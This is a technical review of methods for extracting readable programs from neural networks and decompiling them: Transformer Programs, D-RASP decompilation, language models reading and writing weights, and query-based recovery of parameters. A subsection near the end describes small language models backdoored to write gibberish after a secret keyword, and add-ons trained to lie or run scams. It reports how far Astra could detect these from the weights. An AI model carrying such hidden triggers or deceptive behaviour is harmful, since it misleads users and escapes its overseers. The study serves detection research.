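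Gradient descent cannot choose directly between discrete options, so training starts with mixtures of them. Each choice is a probability distribution with a temperature, like the softmax in knowledge distillation, and the temperature falls during training. If two variables have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets 52.5% of the weight at a temperature of 10, 73% at 1, and over 99.99% at 0.1. At the end, each component uses only its top choice, and a fixed procedure translates the network into a Python program that computes the same function as the discrete network.

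Accuracy exceeded 99% on five of seven small tasks, including reversing and sorting a string, but was 76% for listing symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by over 50% on the hardest version. Friedman and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to training, because one can write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of the tasks.

Later tests were less favourable. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, counted an answer as correct only if every symbol in it was right. With the standard training, the best program for adding numbers got 75% of symbols right but under 3% of whole answers. They raised these figures to 94% and 76% by changing the training examples, the size of the network and the length of training. Accuracy can also fall sharply when the mixtures turn into firm choices. Partway through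 one run, the network with mixtures got 90.5% of sums right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2%.

Reading the code helped to explain errors. One program, which reported how often each symbol occurs in a string, scored 100% on the test sample but output six for a string of seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible outputs stopped at six because no training example had required a seven. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

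Larger programs are harder to understand. The one for listing symbols by frequency had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace why it got a particular input wrong, but they could not recover the whole algorithm. Friedman and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested reading a complex program as a collection of separately understandable features instead of a single algorithm. For instance, one of their sorting programs has a head that attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. This is easy to understand, but it is a rule of thumb that works for short strings rather than a method of sorting.

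### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) developed Transformer Programs into the Discrete Transformer, which is designed to yield short formulas instead of long lists of cases. Each variable is a single number. Attention heads only move numbers between positions, and small feedforward networks, called sub-MLPs, do the arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. As in Transformer Programs, a falling temperature makes each component settle on particular variables, and each attention head on a single position. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

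Extraction then treats the two kinds of component differently:

1. For each attention head, test whether it nearly always copies from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position. If not, test whether it copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. The researchers call these patterns a fixed offset and a windowed extremum.
2. For each sub-MLP, record its inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression on them.
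3. Start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable by its formula until only the inputs are left.

Some heads matched neither pattern, but in the cases the researchers traced, nothing further along used their results.

One task is to determine whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. In the trained network, two heads each copied the previous bit, $p$, and a sub-MLP combined it with the current bit, $x$. Symbolic regression found the formula $3.57(p - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$ for this sub-MLP. The output multiplies this by −0.56 and adds small multiples of $x$ and $p$, giving roughly $x + p - 2xp$, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

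Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer with MIPS on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. By their count, MIPS solved 21 perfectly and the Discrete Transformer solved 20. The table shows the tasks that at least one method did not solve perfectly.

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | Solved | 99% |
| Balanced parentheses | Not solved | 98% |
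| Dividing a binary number by 3 | Not solved | 67% |
| Motion in a magnetic field | Not solved | 2% |

The near tie is weak evidence of how the methods compare on harder problems, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, and included only three of the 30 tasks that MIPS had failed. Their method has a clearer advantage on tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. On five such tasks, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, the extracted programs had typical errors below 0.01.

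The failures fit a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A network with few layers and such simple components has trouble when it must carry a state along the string or combine many positions. For tasks that need a running state, the researchers give the network its own earlier answers as input. This makes the odd-number-of-1s task easy, because the previous answer is the one bit of state the task requires. In binary addition, the carry never appears in the output, so the network would have to recompute it at each step.

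The design also has to suit the task. A small network failed to learn to compute whether the number of 1s among the last three bits was odd when each sub-MLP had two inputs, but succeeded with three. Networks with more components than they needed still learned correct solutions, but their programs repeated the same operation several times. A penalty on the output weights shortened three such programs from 78, 85 and 96 lines to 22, 42 and 34.

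### Whether ordinary networks compute the same way

The main objection to all these methods is that a network built or simplified for extraction may not compute as an ordinary one does. Experiments by Cranmer and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. Graph networks trained on the same task and data produced messages that matched the forces only when the messages were restricted to be compact. The test covered only the message components that varied most, so the unrestricted networks may have represented forces elsewhere, but symbolic regression on the tested components would not have found the force law.

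Zhang and colleagues give a second example, a Discrete Transformer that had to output the larger of the last two numbers. It normally used arithmetic in a sub-MLP, but when they removed the sub-MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. The task was the same, so the difference in algorithm came entirely from the architecture.

Friedman and colleagues argue that analysing ordinary transformers takes much manual work without yielding a complete and faithful description, so they prefer to train networks that are "interpretable by design". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they trade expressive power for readability. They present the influence of the architecture as a benefit, because it lets scientists steer the network towards the kind of formula that is useful in their field. The journal version of the MIPS paper calls the method a proof of concept, meant to show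 that fully automatic extraction is "not impossible".

The objection applies least to the simplification step in MIPS. Apart from the rounding, that step only describes the same network in different coordinates. The objection applies more to choosing the smallest network that can do the task, since a larger one might have learned a different algorithm.

The objection hardly matters to someone who wants a formula for dark matter, or who will run the extracted program in place of the network. But these answers do not help someone who has to check a network already in use, because a readable program from a different network might not reveal the fault they are looking for. They would have to decompile the ordinarily trained network itself.

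## Programs from a network's weights

A decompiler tries to recover a readable program from compiled machine code. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, treat a transformer's weights as the machine code. Their method works on small transformers of the ordinary GPT-2 type, trained in the standard way, whereas the Discrete Transformer is readable because of its special architecture. The method needs the transformer's weights, which an outsider can sometimes recover through queries but usually has to be given.

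### The operations of D-RASP

The method's output is a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. Each program starts with two variables at every position in the string. The variable `token` is a list with one entry for each symbol of the alphabet, equal to 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for the others. The variable `pos` encodes the position's number in the same way. Four operations build everything else:

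- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions. If $q_i$ is a variable at position $i$ and $k_j$ is a variable at position $j$, which is $i$ itself or an earlier position, the score is $q_i^T A k_j$, where $A$ is a matrix written into the program. If both variables are `token` and $A$ is the identity matrix, the score is 1 when the two symbols match and 0 when they don't.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with a softmax, then gives each position the weighted average of some variable over all positions up to that point.
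- `element_wise_op` applies a function to the variables at each position separately.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for every possible next symbol. The final prediction adds these scores together.

A `select` followed by an `aggregate` does the work of an attention head, and `element_wise_op` does the work of a feedforward network.

### Rewriting the weights exactly

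A transformer begins by turning each symbol and its position into a vector. If $t_i$ and $p_i$ are `token` and `pos` at position $i$, this vector is $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are weight matrices. An attention head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ then computes the score

$x_i^T Q^T K x_j = t_i^T (E^T Q^T K E)\, t_j + t_i^T (E^T Q^T K P)\, p_j + p_i^T (P^T Q^T K E)\, t_j + p_i^T (P^T Q^T K P)\, p_j$.

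Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, each of which is a `select` operation. Their matrices are much easier to read than $Q$ and $K$. The matrix $E^T Q^T K E$ has one row and one column per symbol, and the entry in row b and column a is the amount that the symbols add to the score when a position holding b attends to one holding a. The matrix's size depends on the alphabet, not on the number of hidden values in the network.

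The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of the symbols and an average of the positions. Huang and colleagues repeat this layer by layer, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the network. Each feedforward network becomes an element-wise operation that still applies the original network, so the rewriting copies those parts without explaining them.

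Layer normalisation complicates this. Before each step, a transformer subtracts the mean from its vector and divides by the standard deviation. Dividing by a constant would keep the contributions of the symbol and the position separate, because $(6 + 2)/4$ is the same as $6/4 + 2/4$. But the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so after the division each contribution depends on the other. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation without changing the outputs. They prove that if this linear layer-norm assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. The assumption seldom holds exactly in a trained network, so they fit the constants numerically and check how much the outputs change.

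The exact program is usually far too long to read. For example, a transformer with four heads per layer might start with two variables. Each head in the first layer produces a new version of both, which brings the total to ten. Splitting the feedforward step into one function per variable doubles that to 20. Every further layer multiplies the number by ten, so the fourth layer receives 2,000 variables. Each of that layer's four heads needs a `select` for every pair of variables, which makes 16 million lines. The complete program has 16,201,616 lines.

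### Pruning by causal intervention

Most of these lines have almost no effect on the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues replace what one part of the network sends to another with a constant, and see how the predictions change. Testing the connections one at a time would be slow, so they give each connection a gate $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it, and train all the gates together to minimise

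$D_{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \sum \theta$.

The first term measures the difference between the predictions of the original and the pruned network, averaged over sampled inputs. The second is $\lambda$ times the expected number of remaining connections, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program. Training also sets the constants that replace the removed connections.

The method doesn't have to write out all 16 million lines, because it first removes connections between whole heads and feedforward networks, and each connection stands for many lines. Later rounds split what is left into separate routes and individual `select` terms, and prune those. Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining matrix or function with a simple one from a library, such as "same symbol" or "previous position".

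The rewriting needs only the weights, but the pruning also needs data. A connection may be essential for some inputs and unnecessary for others, and the weights don't show which inputs the network will receive. If no sampled string contained a repeated symbol, for instance, the pruning could delete whatever the network uses to deal with repeats. The constants for layer normalisation also depend on the inputs, because they replace a quantity that varies between inputs. Huang and colleagues pruned on random strings of up to 150 symbols drawn from each task, so the program is fitted to those strings.

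Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. An input counts as a match only if the two make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. For an answer of 50 symbols with independent errors, about 99.8% of the individual predictions would have to agree to reach the threshold. The threshold is much easier to reach when the answer is a single bit, since guessing would already match half the time. Although the method began with an exact rewriting, the decompiled programs matched on 95% of inputs on average, leaving about one in twenty unexplained.

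### The most frequent character

One of the tasks is to read a string and output its most frequent character. For a transformer with a single layer and a single head, the exact program has 13 lines: four `select` operations, two `aggregate` operations, one feedforward step, five projections and the final prediction. The pruned program has three:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
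3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

In line 1, the empty brackets mean that no `select` is left, so every position gets the same weight and `a1` is the share of each symbol in the input. Suppose the string is babcba, with one marker at the start and another at the end. That makes eight positions, so the shares are 3/8 for b, 2/8 for a, and 1/8 for c and for each marker. Line 2 uses each symbol's share as its score. The library multiplies its matrices by 10,000, so b scores 3,750 and a scores 2,500. The softmax in line 3 then assigns almost all the probability to b.

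Huang and colleagues got the same three-line program from a one-layer transformer with four heads and from the four-layer transformer, although the exact programs for these networks have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. They trained ten copies of the smaller network from different random starting weights. After pruning, the ten networks had seven different sets of connections, but all gave the same program. Different heads can do the counting, and the program doesn't show which one does.

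### Copying, sorting and brackets

Another program copies a string of distinct numbers, such as 14 23 6 9. Its first `aggregate` gives each position the number just before it. The second finds an earlier position whose preceding number equals the current one. After writing 23, the network finds the 6, which followed 23 in the original string, and writes 6 next. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head and have found it in large language models.

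In the sorting program, each number attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than itself, so after writing 9 the network finds 10. If there is no larger number, attention spreads over many positions, which causes the feedforward step to end the list.

The program decompiled from the transformer for brackets nested up to four deep shows how the network computes depth, which an automaton cannot reveal. An automaton for this language has a state for each depth and moves between them. The transformer cannot track depth this way. Its program instead computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, which occurs exactly once. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference between the first two equals the start marker's share, so the depth is one. The program allows another opening bracket as long as this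 difference is below four times the marker's share. Each bracket changes the shares less as the string grows, so this network would probably lose precision on very long strings, unlike the automaton.

The method still leaves some interpretation to people. In the published programs, library entries replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the feedforward functions. For the rest, a person has to study a matrix or a set of sample inputs and outputs. The sorting program uses no library entries.

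### Which transformers the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. A network that still does well on the longer strings has achieved length generalisation. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalise this way on tasks with short RASP programs, but nobody had shown that the trained networks run such programs. The table counts tasks, using the network that generalised best on each one.

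| Type of task | Generalised, decompiled | Generalised, not decompiled | Did not generalise, not decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

None of the networks in the table that failed to generalise could be decompiled. One of them, trained on the even-number-of-1s task, was right on 94% of strings of up to 50 symbols but only 63% of those with more than 100.

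The relationship between whether a network generalises and whether it can be decompiled is strong, but has exceptions in both directions. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different starting weights. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, which interleaves three strings of bits and asks for the more frequent bit in each, none generalised but two could be decompiled.

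How well extraction works also depends on when training stops. Decompilation failed on an earlier saved version of one copying network, even though it was already 99.9% accurate on short strings and 81% accurate on the longest ones. Decompilation worked on the final version, which was 99.1% accurate on the longest strings. Merrill and Tsilivis similarly found that extraction from recurrent networks worked better after extra training.

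### Two readings of failure

When decompilation fails, the network may contain no short program and instead rely on a collection of rules of thumb that happen to work on short strings. Huang and colleagues favour this explanation for the networks that did not generalise, and regard the failures as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method. Theory also predicts one of the failures among the networks that did generalise. The language in that case consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which only 2s follow the last 0, and C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express it. The network made no errors on the test strings, but they may not have included the difficult cases.

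The method may instead have missed a program that was there. This can happen if the linear layer-norm assumption fails or if the feedforward networks do not split into simple parts. The best evidence for this comes from the bracket languages. The method found counting programs for nesting limits of 2, 4 and 12, but failed at the layer-norm step for a limit of 3, even though that network was perfect on every length tested. It would be odd if only a limit of 3 required a complicated algorithm, although this network may have learned one.

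Two further experiments help to distinguish the readings. Huang and colleagues first kept the original layer normalisation and pruned again. Most of the networks they had failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections, so layer normalisation was not the only obstacle. They then took six networks that were nearly perfect on short strings and poor on long ones, and required the program to match them on short strings only. Three passed the layer-norm step and could be pruned, which suggests that the long strings, where the networks' answers were erratic, had caused their earlier failures. The other three still failed, even though the program now had to reproduce only behaviour that was almost entirely correct.

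Researchers can check a successful decompilation on new inputs, but a failure is harder to interpret because searches of this kind don't prove that no short program exists.

### Tracr

One can test a decompiler more directly on a network that is certain to contain a short program. *Tracr* (2023), by Lindner and colleagues, introduced a compiler that produces such networks by turning RASP programs into transformer weights. The example on DeepMind's page for the compiler reverses a string:

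```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

In "cat", the positions are 0, 1 and 2, so the opposite positions are 2, 1 and 0. Position 0 therefore selects position 2 and copies its "t". According to the summary in *Laboratory for Interpretability* (2025), the compiler splits a program into small steps, works out which values each step can produce, and assigns each step to attention or to a feedforward network. It then arranges the steps in layers, fills the gaps with blocks that do nothing, and generates the weights. A later compiler, *ALTA*, can also express loops.

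In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used the Tracr compiler to generate a large set of weights paired with their programs, and trained a model to recover the program from the weights. The correct program is known for compiled weights, but they are easier to decompile than trained ones because a person chose each step of the program and the compiler gave it a definite place in the network. Success on compiled weights is therefore weak evidence that a decompiler would work on a trained network.

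### Networks written by a language model

The same question of origin arises with recent work on large language models. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write and read the weights of small networks directly, which they call weight-space programming. In one experiment, they asked Astra for a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code.

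The network scored 517. A network of the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that this baseline was probably weak, since another group reports about 679 for a well-tuned version of PPO, though that group may have calculated the score differently.

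Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the experiment and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't recalling an existing network, they also asked it for networks to play mirror-image and upside-down versions of Breakout. These networks averaged 515, whereas a network written for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

They then asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the written Breakout network into Python. Each model had the weights, the architecture and the game's source code. It could use Python to analyse the weights, but was told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

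Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also show that two hidden units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network has no connections to the bricks, so it ignores them.

The two models also decompiled three networks written by other language models, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The resulting programs reproduced the networks' behaviour in every state tested, including their mistakes, so the match did not depend on the network playing well. When Goworek and colleagues withheld all information about Breakout, both models still wrote programs that reproduced the outputs of Astra's network. Both also worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid.

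### Reading trained networks

Takehi and colleagues also tested Astra on four networks that they had trained with PPO to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of one network at a time and asked which game the network played. Astra, again without tools, got all four right. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the correct game in 12 of 12 attempts. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the answers came from the weights.

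However, naming a game requires much less than recovering a program. These networks take as input a 10 × 10 grid with five channels labelled by role, such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights correspond to a known square of the grid and a known kind of object. If an object never appears on some square during training, the weights from that input receive no training signal and stay small. The first-layer weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted them as maps with three lines of Python. The Breakout paddle shows up as a row along the bottom, and the Pac-Man channel has the shape of the maze.

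To find out whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games and asked about each one three times:

- In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. However, it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when in fact the player hits a mole with the "do nothing" action. An earlier network, trained for less time, used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six.
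- In a game where a falling asteroid must hit a spaceship, Astra described the moving target on the bottom row and the obstacles on the way down. It never noticed that the spaceship fires the obstacles, and it called the game Frogger all three times.
- In a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row and fires with "up" and "down". One answer correctly inferred this from the strong weights on two actions that never move the player. The other two described the targets as things to catch.

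Some of these omissions are more serious than others. A network that chooses moves has to encode when to hit a mole, so a full account of its algorithm should include that. But it can dodge obstacles without representing where they come from, so the weights may not contain that information.

### Why the two kinds of weights differ

The written Breakout network was easy to turn into Python because it was close to a program from the start. Takehi and colleagues' notes from Astra describe a plan to predict where the ball will land and move there, and the weights implement that plan. The result looks quite different from a trained network.

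| | Written by Astra | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

Large weights make units behave like switches. Suppose a unit applies tanh to its total input. An input of 200 or −200 gives practically 1 or −1, so an if-statement can replace the unit. An input of 0.5 gives 0.46, and a small change in any incoming value alters the output slightly. A trained unit that adds up hundreds of such small contributions has no obvious translation into a rule. PPO adjusts whichever weights improve the score, whether or not this keeps the parts separate.

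Whether the weights were written or trained may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The models that decompiled the written network could use Python, while Astra read the trained networks without tools. One task was to write a program that chooses moves, and the other was to describe the game. A fairer comparison would give a language model the same tools and instructions for a written network and a trained one that play the same game.

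A test on handwritten digits suggests why trained networks may often have no short program to find. Astra wrote a network without seeing any images, using detectors for strokes and loops. It recognised 49.6% of digits on average, compared with 82.0% for matching each image against the average image of each digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same size. Breakout needs only a few rules, but nobody has a comparably short set of rules for recognising a handwritten 9. The trained network's advantage probably comes from many small distinctions that would make any faithful program long.

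### What the critics object to

Maier (*Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) accepts that Astra wrote working networks but describes this as compiling a hand-designed algorithm, which does not show that the model understands trained weights. Maier also notes that the reading experiments were small, covering four game networks and three networks that draw shapes. The replication partly addresses this by repeating the tests and adding new games, but most of its results come from one to five runs per task.

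Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the original post used one name for different techniques. Only three of its experiments, all on small networks, relied on raw weights alone. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could analyse the weights with Python and sometimes also run the model.

This applies to the post's best-known result. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra found and removed a direction in the hidden states that made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space. Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have found the same fix by comparing texts that loop with texts that don't. The edit usefully repairs one fault, but it does not recover the procedure the model uses to solve problems.

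One experiment on small language models did recover part of a mechanism. Astra multiplied weight matrices, much as D-RASP does, to find which attention heads copy earlier text. Maier reports that its answers agreed exactly with measurements of the heads in all three models. The method was already known, but the result shows that a language model can apply it to trained weights without help.

Smaller models can read some of the same information, though less reliably. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports correct answers for three of the four game networks, each after about an hour of computing. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 for shuffled weights.

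### Poisoned language models

Reading weights would be especially useful for finding hidden behaviour that ordinary tests might never trigger. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, teaching one model in each pair to write gibberish after a secret keyword, and asked Astra to identify that model from the weights without running any code. It succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they had been added at the end, which could easily be luck. It also identified an add-on trained to lie or run scams in 23 of 32 cases, but did no better than chance with add-ons whose harmful behaviour depended on a keyword. It never found a keyword or described what a harmful model would do. When it correctly identified models poisoned throughout training, Astra relied on a few rare symbols whose weights showed signs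 of training in only one of the two models. These symbols probably came from the gibberish, but Astra treated them as the trigger.

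## What behaviour reveals about internals, and what internals leave open

The decompilers in the previous section start from a network's weights, which its owner may keep secret. Someone who can only query such a network can still learn something about how it works inside, though even the weights may not be enough to determine which algorithm it runs.

Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, gave early evidence that a network's outputs can reveal how it was built and trained. They trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits that differed in 12 respects, such as the number of layers and the training algorithm. They then trained another network to guess these details from a classifier's outputs on 100 images. Its guesses about new classifiers were right 73.4% of the time on average, against 34.9% for chance. They were right 94.9%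 of the time about whether a classifier used max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The average fell to 39.5% when the network was given only the most likely digit for each image instead of a probability for every digit.

All these classifiers came from one family, so the task was to choose among known options. Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of network, exact outputs determine the weights.

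### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns a negative total into 0. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces, and the function's slope changes only where some unit switches on or off.

Suppose a network has one input, $x$, and one hidden layer. Its output is 0 up to $x = 1$, rises with a slope of 2 until $x = 3$, and then falls with a slope of −1. The two changes of slope come from two hidden units, which switch at 1 and 3. The slope changes by +2 at the first and −3 at the second, and the flat stretch on the left shows that both units are off there. The network therefore computes

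$2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 3)$.

The outputs still don't determine the order of the units or the scale of each one. Because ReLU$(2x - 2)$ is exactly twice ReLU$(x - 1)$, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes no output.

With two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each first-layer unit switches along a straight line, and the equation of the line gives the unit's weights up to scale. A second-layer unit switches along a line that bends. For example, a unit whose total input is ReLU$(x)$ + 2 ReLU$(y)$ − 2 switches along $x + 2y = 2$ where $x$ and $y$ are both positive, and along $x = 2$ where $y$ is negative. These two pieces meet at $y = 0$, where the first-layer unit ReLU$(y)$ switches. The bend there shows that ReLU$(y)$ feeds the second-layer unit, and its angle depends on the weight between them.

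Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that this works at any depth. The places where the slope changes determine how many layers and units a fully connected ReLU network has. They also determine its weights, apart from the order and scale of the units. The theorem has several conditions:

- The investigator can query any real-valued input and gets exact outputs.
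- The function changes slope wherever any unit switches. This can fail if, for some inputs, a whole layer is off.
- The switching boundaries of every two connected units cross somewhere. If two connected units are never on together, for example, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on any output, so no query could reveal that weight.
- The network is not one of a set of exceptions so rare that random weights almost never produce one.

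Hand-chosen weights are more likely to be exceptions. In the hand-built network for the even-number-of-1s task, both units switch where $a + b = x$, so someone observing a single update would see one boundary instead of two.

In tests on small networks, Rolnick and Körding very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. They note that adding noise to the outputs stops their method from working.

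Querying an automaton reveals less about its internals than querying a ReLU network does, because strings of symbols have no slopes to measure, and accept-or-reject answers determine only the smallest automaton that would give those answers. The ReLU theorem depends on exact numbers and on inputs that ordinary testing would never include. Most of the boundaries inside a digit classifier probably lie among images that don't look like anything recognisable, so a high fidelity score on real digits would not determine its weights.

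### Attention heads

The argument is shorter for a single attention head. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a head that takes in a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each with $d$ entries. The head scores each vector as $x_i^T W x_N$, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a single number, the weighted average of the values $x_i^T v$. The unknowns are the matrix $W$ and the vector $v$.

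Let $d = 1$, so that $W$, $v$ and the inputs are ordinary numbers. If the list contains only the number 1, that number gets all the attention and the output is $v$, say 2. If the list is 2, 1, the output is a weighted average of the values 4 and 2. An output of 3.5 means the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 3 to 1. In a softmax, the logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two scores, $2W - W = W$. So $W = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

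In general, each output gives one linear equation in the entries of $W$. $W$ has $d^2$ entries and $v$ has $d$, so $d^2 + d$ suitable queries are enough as long as $v$ isn't zero. For a head of width 64, that is 4,160 queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that learning the same head from random examples is much harder, because the learner cannot choose inputs that isolate one unknown at a time.

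Exactness matters here too, because a tiny error in the output can become a large error in $W$. For example, an attention weight of 0.999 corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, and a weight of 0.9995 to one of 7.6. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that approximate outputs are enough, but only if the weights are bounded, the non-zero entries of $v$ are not too small, and the errors shrink as $d$ grows.

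Transformers with different parameters can give identical answers to every query. A transformer computes $W$ as the product of a key matrix and a query matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves $W$ unchanged. If two heads have the same $W$, the output depends only on the sum of their $v$ vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore conclude that queries cannot in general determine the parameters of several heads.

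Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, avoid this problem by counting heads with the same $W$ as one and dropping any that cancel out. The remaining heads are uniquely determined except for their order. They prove that $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries with exact outputs recover these heads, where $H$ is the number left after merging. Eight heads of width 64 need 131,057 queries, about four for each unknown number. With approximate outputs, the possible error in the weights grows without limit as the heads become harder to tell apart.

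These results assume that the investigator knows the architecture and can enter any vector. A language model has many layers, and its users can enter only symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Kim and Kim cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues that extracted only the width and one matrix from production language models.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 is 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The two networks they studied most closely got all 3,481 possible sums right. One had ordinary attention, while the other always gave the two numbers equal weight.

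Both networks had learned to represent numbers as points on circles, with the number $n$ at an angle of $360° \times kn/p$ for some whole number $k$. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.866), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.866, 0.5).

The Clock procedure adds the angles. A network can't read an angle directly, but it can multiply coordinates:

$\cos(A + B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$ and $\sin(A + B) = \cos A \sin B + \sin A \cos B$.

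For 10 + 5 this gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, where 3 is. Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score of $\cos(30°(a + b - c))$, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0.866 for its neighbours.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 5 is (−0.183, −0.183), and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is (0.683, 0.683). Both lie on one line through the centre of the circle, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 3. Each answer has a line of its own, and the points nearest to it form two opposite slices. The network therefore has to find the right line while ignoring which side of the centre the midpoint is on. For a midpoint $(u, v)$, it can do so approximately with absolute values:

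$|u| - |v|$ and $\dfrac{|u + v| - |u - v|}{\sqrt{2}}$.

For 10 + 5 these are 0 and 0.259, again in the direction of 3. ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, because $|u|$ is ReLU$(u)$ + ReLU$(-u)$, whereas attention is naturally suited to the Clock's multiplication.

The result points in the right direction but is shorter than the Clock's, because the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by $|\cos(15°(a - b))|$.

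| Sum | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 1 | 0.966 |
| 6 + 9 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 10 + 5 | 1 | 0.259 |
| 9 + 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A Pizza network needs several circles with different values of $k$, so that pairs nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

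### Telling the two networks apart

Zhong and colleagues used two main measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first number's vector with how it responds to the same changes in the second's. In the Pizza procedure the two effects are equal, because the network adds the vectors before doing anything else. In the Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the score for the correct answer varies among sums with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all sums. It is low if the difference accounts for most of the variation, as in the Pizza procedure.

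| Measure | Equal attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

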